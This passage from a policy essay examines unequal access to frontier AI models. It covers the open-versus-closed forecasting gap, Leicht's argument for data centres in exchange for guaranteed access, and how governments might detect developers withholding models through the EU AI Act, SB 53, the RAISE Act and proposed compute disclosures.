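Open models are weaker forecasters than closed ones, but estimates of the gap vary. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) put them a few months to a year behind. In Metaculus's early 2026 comparison, the best open model, DeepSeek 3.2, averaged 7.22 points, against 11.32 for GPT-5.1. At 0.9 points of progress a month, that gap is about four and a half months, though the margins of error overlap. The gap is larger in a June 2026 copy of Metaculus's running leaderboard, *Measuring the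 forecasting accuracy of AI*, where Kimi K2 had 12.53 points and Claude Opus 4.5 had 19.54, a difference of nearly eight months at the same rate.

Outside forecasters can narrow the gap with AI developers by fine-tuning open models. Mantic, a forecasting company, fine-tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on questions with known answers, and the tuned model matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro in Mantic's own tests. Those tests used past questions, whose answers a model may have seen in training, and nobody has confirmed the result on future questions. Open models also become less accurate as their training data ages. For this reason, Metaculus ignores forecasts that a model makes more than a year after its first.

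Open models are a much worse fallback if Nardo is right about uplift. They trail the best public model, which trails the best internal one, so the delays add up. If public models are three months behind and open ones another four and a half, someone relying on an open model in May 2029 would have an uplift of about 5, compared with 84 for a paying customer and 1,700 for an insider. The gap between open and public models might also grow. Anthropic says that several Chinese developers, including the makers of the best open models, have trained on Claude's answers. If developers stopped selling their best models, those answers would no longer be available to copy, and open models would probably fall further behind when outsiders most needed them.

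### What outsiders propose

Nardo looked for ways to keep access equal and found no good ones. Outsiders could explain to developers' staff why their work needs the best models, or press each company to publish a policy on who gets them. Outsiders could also improve their own security, which senior employees at the developers told Nardo was the most useful step. But better security wouldn't have got anyone into Project Glasswing, which chose organisations for the importance of their software, and a few weeks later the obstacle was a lack of US citizenship. A group with enough money could buy a data centre and rent it only to developers that share their best models, which might work while chips are scarce. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests that developers take on pseudo-employees, who would have staff access but no shares in the company, much as some bank regulators work full-time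 inside the banks they supervise. Developers could take only a limited number, and the pseudo-employees would probably have to sign strict secrecy agreements, which would be awkward for anyone whose job is to warn the public. Kokotajlo would go furthest, by requiring developers to sell the public any model their own employees use. That would close the gap between employees and everyone else, but it would also give the model to people who want to misuse it and need a law that no government has proposed.

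## Governments that depend on another country's models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, so most governments rely on models that a foreign company can withdraw and a foreign government can block. These governments need the models for work such as finding weaknesses in public computer systems or analysing a budget. They also need to know what developers are holding back so that they can prepare for unreleased models.

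### Why Leicht expects access to narrow

In his May 2026 essay *Cut Off*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, expected security worries, scarce compute and US government control to reinforce one another until only selected customers had full access to the best models. He was arguing against the many people in middle powers, meaning prosperous countries without a frontier developer, who assume that AI will be cheap and plentiful and that models a little behind the best will do. When he wrote, Anthropic had just limited Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, and OpenAI had similarly restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber, its hacking model.

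The risk of misuse gives developers a reason to let defenders use a model before everyone else. Leicht thinks US officials will want to make this a rule, partly to protect the public and partly to help intelligence agencies. An agency that keeps a stock of unknown software flaws for its own use would like to learn which ones a new model can find before anyone fixes them. Developers also fear theft, so they hesitate to run their models in foreign data centres with weak security. Distillation is another concern, because if rivals can copy a model within six months, its developer has only that long to earn back what the research cost. Leicht therefore expects stricter identity checks and conditions that depend on a customer's country.

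Leicht contrasts frontier models with ordinary software. Microsoft pays almost nothing to supply one more copy of a program, so a large foreign market could always count on getting it. A frontier model uses chips for every answer, and when the chips are all busy, a developer can serve a new country only by serving someone else less. Leicht grants that developers still gain from entering new markets, but he doubts that a country's willingness to buy will do much to secure access.

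A developer whose chips are fully occupied, as Anthropic's were in early 2026, has a reason to turn away foreign customers to free up computing power. That applies much more to a country's businesses and citizens than to its government. A ministry that spent $10 million a year on Claude would use about $1.5 million of compute, at the average price of $6.80 per dollar of compute. This is less than 0.01% of what Anthropic was using, so developers don't need to turn away ministries to save chips.

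Leicht also argues that falling costs won't solve the problem. A model as good as Mythos may be very cheap in a year, he says, but the next Mythos will cost more than the first, and countries competing with each other need the best. So far prices have fallen instead, with output from Mythos 5.2 costing about a third as much as output from Mythos Preview. The newer model may use more tokens on each job, which would offset some of the saving.

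The US government could restrict other countries' access to American models to serve its own interests. The Trump administration tends to bargain over trade, intelligence and technology together, so Leicht expects some administration to use access to AI as leverage sooner or later. The government could also give American companies priority access to tokens. Congress considered a similar rule for chips in the GAIN Act, which proposed giving American buyers first refusal.

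He predicted that a new model would go first to US national security agencies, then to trusted defenders, most of them American, and then to companies that pass strict checks. Everyone else would use it through chatbots and similar products, and would get unrestricted access only when the next generation was on its way. Weeks later, the US export controls on Anthropic's models showed that Washington was ready to cut off foreign users. But the controls lasted 18 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since sold their flagship models worldwide through their APIs. So far, his prediction fits the versions without hacking safeguards well but other releases poorly.

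### Data centres in exchange for guaranteed access

Leicht proposes that US allies offer American cloud companies and developers good terms for building data centres, such as cheap electricity, in return for a contract that always gives the host country frontier models. If the company breaks the contract, the host cuts the power, leaving the company with an expensive building it can't use. If the US government tries to impose restrictions, it has to face American companies that have invested heavily abroad. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes a podcast on AI and other global problems, he described the minimum as access on a par with the US commercial market.

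Suppose that a site provides compute S, that the host country's own use takes up a fraction a of it, and that each unit of compute is worth v to the developer. By cutting the host off, the developer frees aS for its researchers. If the host then turns off the power, the developer loses all of S. It comes out ahead by

aSv − Sv = −(1 − a)Sv,

which is a loss whenever the host uses less than the whole site. With a at 10%, the developer would give up ten chips to gain one. A shortage raises v and makes the loss larger. So the guarantee ought to hold best when chips are scarcest, provided that the company believes the host would really turn off the power.

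A country that hosts a data centre could threaten to turn off its power if the country loses access to a model, but the developer might not believe the threat. The host would lose the site's jobs and income, and possibly services its own citizens use, without getting the model back. With some warning, the data centre's owner could also ship the chips elsewhere and lose only the building. The owner is often not the company that decides who gets the model. If Anthropic cut off a country where Amazon had built the data centre, turning off the power would hurt Amazon first. A contract guaranteeing access would have to bind both companies.

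Parity with American customers protects a country from discrimination, which is the danger Leicht mainly has in mind. It does not help if a developer withdraws a model from everybody and keeps it for research, because American customers would lose access too. A promise of "frontier capabilities" goes further, but the parties would have to agree on whether that means the best model on sale or the best model the developer has. A host that insisted on the second would need a way to find out what the developer has.

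A contract also can't override an order from Washington like the one in June. Leicht counts on American technology companies to lobby against such orders, but the June order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the companies with the most to lose.

Few countries have the leverage to ask for these terms. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the United Arab Emirates couldn't demand much in return for its data centres, because it had trouble even persuading Washington to let it import the chips.

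In May Leicht was confident that middle powers couldn't solve the problem by building their own frontier models, though he wanted them to keep some ability to build as a contingency. He now wants a group of allied democracies to build frontier models together for about $500 billion over four years, according to Tom Reed's summary of a later interview with him. That is $125 billion a year, about three times Anthropic's rate of spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Open-weight models would be a far cheaper fallback, but they are months behind the best models on sale.

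### What governments received in 2026

| Government | What it received | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Mythos Preview, including for national security departments; agreements to see models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release | Testing and working |
| United Kingdom | Mythos Preview before its launch, through the AI Security Institute; reportedly not Mythos 5.1 | Testing |
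| European Union | GPT-5.5-Cyber in May; Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by September, through its cybersecurity agency, ENISA; not Mythos 5.1 | Testing, except that the terms for GPT-5.5-Cyber are unclear |

The US government is the only one known to have deployed Mythos. Anthropic helped it test the model and then deploy it in sensitive departments, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times and Bloomberg. As of June, Britain's institute was the only body outside the United States known to have access, which it had used to evaluate the model.

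The EU waited much longer. Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, but the two sides then spent months arguing over its type and scope. Mediafax reports that they disagreed partly over how much Anthropic could see of European systems while ENISA used the model. Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*, a Bulgarian summary of CNBC's reporting, also says Anthropic told Brussels that it needed US permission, and that the administration generally opposed sharing the model with other governments because it wanted to keep its lead in AI. June's export controls then complicated the talks further.

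On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Selected partners had received the model three months earlier, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) points out. By the time of the Commission's announcement, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA won't get. The British institute didn't get it either, according to a single unnamed source in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story. If that is right, even Britain, the foreign government with the best access, fell behind over the summer.

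No source gives a chip shortage as a reason for any of this, and a few testers use very few chips. Not every American developer kept Europe waiting. ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), about a week after OpenAI began releasing it. It isn't clear whether ENISA had a version without the usual refusals.

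None of this access helps a government's economists or policy analysts, because ENISA and the British institute received the models to study them. An analyst in Paris can use Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra only as an ordinary customer, and would have lost Fable 5 in June like everybody else. The public models are probably good enough for most government work, but a government that depended on them daily would have had no special protection, whatever its cybersecurity agency had negotiated.

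### Whether a government would notice a withdrawal

A developer could keep its next model in-house while customers went on using the current one, and the only visible sign would be the lack of a successor. Releases can also slow for other reasons, such as longer safety testing or a failed training run, so officials might take many months to conclude that a developer was holding back.

Voluntary reviews can shorten that time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, which allowed it to compare them with public ones. METR found that the best internal models were about two months ahead on average in February and March 2026. A developer that wanted to hide its progress could refuse the next review, although the refusal would itself be a warning. Governments can get a right to this information only through law, and laws differ in how they treat models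 that nobody outside the company can use.

#### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act doesn't state clearly whether it covers models used only inside the company that developed them. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, considers the question open and sets out the arguments on both sides. The Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system, which is a model together with the software and tools around it. It applies to systems that a company supplies "for own use in the Union", but to general-purpose models only once a company places them on the market. However, Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools and permissions to run experiments or change code, so most models that do substantial work inside a developer would count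 as on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, read the recital the same way.

A developer could argue in several ways that the Act doesn't apply. The same recital exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The developer could claim that research on a future model isn't essential to anything it sells today, though a regulator could answer that the future model is the product. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think commercial model development shouldn't qualify. Location may be the most practical defence. The Act covers systems that people use in the EU and output that reaches the EU, so a developer might avoid it by keeping a model and its results away from European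 staff.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice must send regulators a detailed Model Report for each model they have on the market. The report must describe how the model has been used, including in developing other models, and outline how the company intends to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. A report on a public model could therefore mention an unreleased one that was helping to improve it.

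For a model that stays in-house, regulators mainly get reports of serious incidents and the company's Safety and Security Framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. Officials therefore know least about the models that would concern them most. A developer that stopped releasing models would have to update the reports on its existing products when their abilities changed materially, but it would not have to write new ones.

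#### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, explicitly cover internal use. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer has to publish a report on a model only when it releases that model. OpenBrain uses a similar definition in *AI 2027* to avoid showing Agent-2 to the British testers. But the laws also require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, and to review those risks before using a model "extensively" in-house. Every quarter, these developers must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments.

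| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential summary of risks from internal use | Every quarter | Every quarter |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

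The quarterly summaries are the most likely way for a government to learn that a strong model exists and isn't on sale. They would probably cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company's staff used heavily. But neither law defines "extensively", so a developer that gave a model to one small research team might decide it had nothing to report. Because the summaries concern catastrophic risk, a developer that had judged a model safe for internal use also wouldn't have to explain why it wasn't selling it.

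Kwon and Casper find three gaps in all the laws they study. First, terms such as "extensively" leave it unclear when internal use counts. The laws also treat a model as a finished product that regulators can assess at a fixed point, but a developer can change an internal model every day. A company might assess a model in January, train it on its own code throughout February, and call each change too small to report. Finally, officials can't check what a company tells them about an internal model, because customers, researchers and journalists can't see what it does as they can with a public one.

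A strong law can fail if officials don't know which developers to ask for information. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, has this weakness. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but only if officials knew to ask. The bill would also ban the release of models that don't comply, but that wouldn't deter a company that doesn't plan to release its models. Kwon and Casper point out that such a company could ignore its duty to hand over information for years without being caught, unless a whistleblower came forward.

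Even good reports would reach few governments. Californian officials may pass the reports they receive to the state's legislature and governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Kwon and Casper mention no provision for foreign governments. New York's office may choose to share its reports with other government bodies. A European ministry would have to depend on the AI Act, on what developers choose to publish, or on an ally's goodwill.

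### Disclosures that would show where the chips went

A government would need to know that a model exists to notice that its developer was holding it back, and would need figures on compute to notice that the developer was taking compute from customers to do more research. Most proposals from 2026 would give governments information about which models exist, but not figures on compute.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. The reports would cover what the models can do, what staff use them for, how the company keeps them safe and who may use them. The four items they would put first include how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones, which is close to a direct measure of the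 model access gap. The other three cover monitoring for bad behaviour, safety measures, and how much of the work on training systems is reviewed by a human expert.

The only question about compute on their list, which didn't make the top four, asks what share of a company's "internal inference" goes to internally deployed models. Internal inference is the compute a company spends running models for its own purposes. Suppose a developer uses 30 units of compute for customers, 60 for training and experiments, and 10 for running models for its own staff, half of that on unreleased models. The reported share is 50%. If the developer then moves 15 units from customers to experiments, the share is still 50%. If staff instead use 8 of their 10 units on unreleased models, the share rises to 80%, although customers still get 30 units.

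Charnock and colleagues count any model that staff use for sensitive work as internally deployed, even if it is also on sale, because such models can be dangerous too. A regulator interested in withheld models would therefore have to ask about them separately.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including the distribution of compute. They expect compute to shift towards internal inference as AI systems take over research. They summarise this measure as the split among research activities, so it would also need to include the compute used to serve customers to show whether customers were losing out.

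The other measure is compute as a percentage of all spending on AI research, which should rise as machines replace staff. It is easy to calculate but not very sensitive. If Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research in the first half of 2026, at least $5.93 billion of it on compute, the figure was at least 61%. Moving another $1 billion of compute from customers to research would have raised it only to about 65%, even though paying customers would have lost two fifths of the compute that served them.

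Chan and colleagues advise governments to collect both measures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would make companies more willing to take part, but they could hide a shift by a single developer, which is what a government most wants to see. If one of five equally large developers moved 20% of its compute from customers to research, the industry's figure would change by only four percentage points.

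| Disclosure | Would it reveal an unreleased model? | Would it reveal a shift of compute to research? |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly risk summaries (California, New York) | Probably, if staff use the model "extensively" | No |
| Model Reports under the EU's Code | Perhaps, if it helps to develop a public model | No |
| How internal and public models differ (Charnock and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| Share of internal inference on internally deployed models (Charnock and colleagues) | Yes, if unreleased models are listed separately | Rarely |
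| Distribution of compute (Chan and colleagues) | No | Yes, if it includes customers |
| Compute as a share of research spending (Chan and colleagues) | No | Weakly |

Developers have reasons to resist reporting compute. A sudden change in the figures could reveal to competitors that a new training run had begun, and Charnock and colleagues worry that rivals who saw one company move chips to its own research would rush to do the same. They recommend publishing rounded figures and giving details only to regulators or to outside reviewers who sign secrecy agreements. That would deal with most of the danger, but it would again leave out foreign governments.

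According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has published figures on its staff's productivity, the role of AI in its development work and the resources used, and OpenAI has published figures on how fast its experiments run and how often people have to step in. Neither company has named a level at which it would slow down or limit anything. The paper also mentions a proposal for a mandatory delay before a developer may use a new model for AI research. This would reduce what a developer gains by keeping a model to itself, but regulators would have to know about the model to enforce the delay.

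Kwon and Casper discuss a rule that would help dependent governments. A company's duties could begin once it had used a certain amount of compute to run a model, whether or not it had released the model. Regulators could check this more easily than whether use was "extensive", and developers would have to track the compute their internal models use. Another of their options is to bar a company from releasing models until it follows the rules on internal use. This would be awkward for dependent countries because their citizens would lose access as a result of the developer's conduct, and it would do little to deter a company that preferred to keep its models in-house.

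Foreign governments can currently learn more about AI developers' compute from company accounts than through AI laws. Anthropic's prospectus let outsiders estimate what share of its compute served paying customers. Anthropic is now a listed company and must report every quarter, so anyone can track that share if it keeps publishing the same breakdown. OpenAI, Google and Meta publish no comparable figures.

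A country that hosts a developer's data centres could offer cheap electricity on the condition that the developer gives it access to its models and regularly reports how it divides its compute between research and customers. The figures would have to cover the developer's compute worldwide, since it could serve customers from the host country and do all its research at home.
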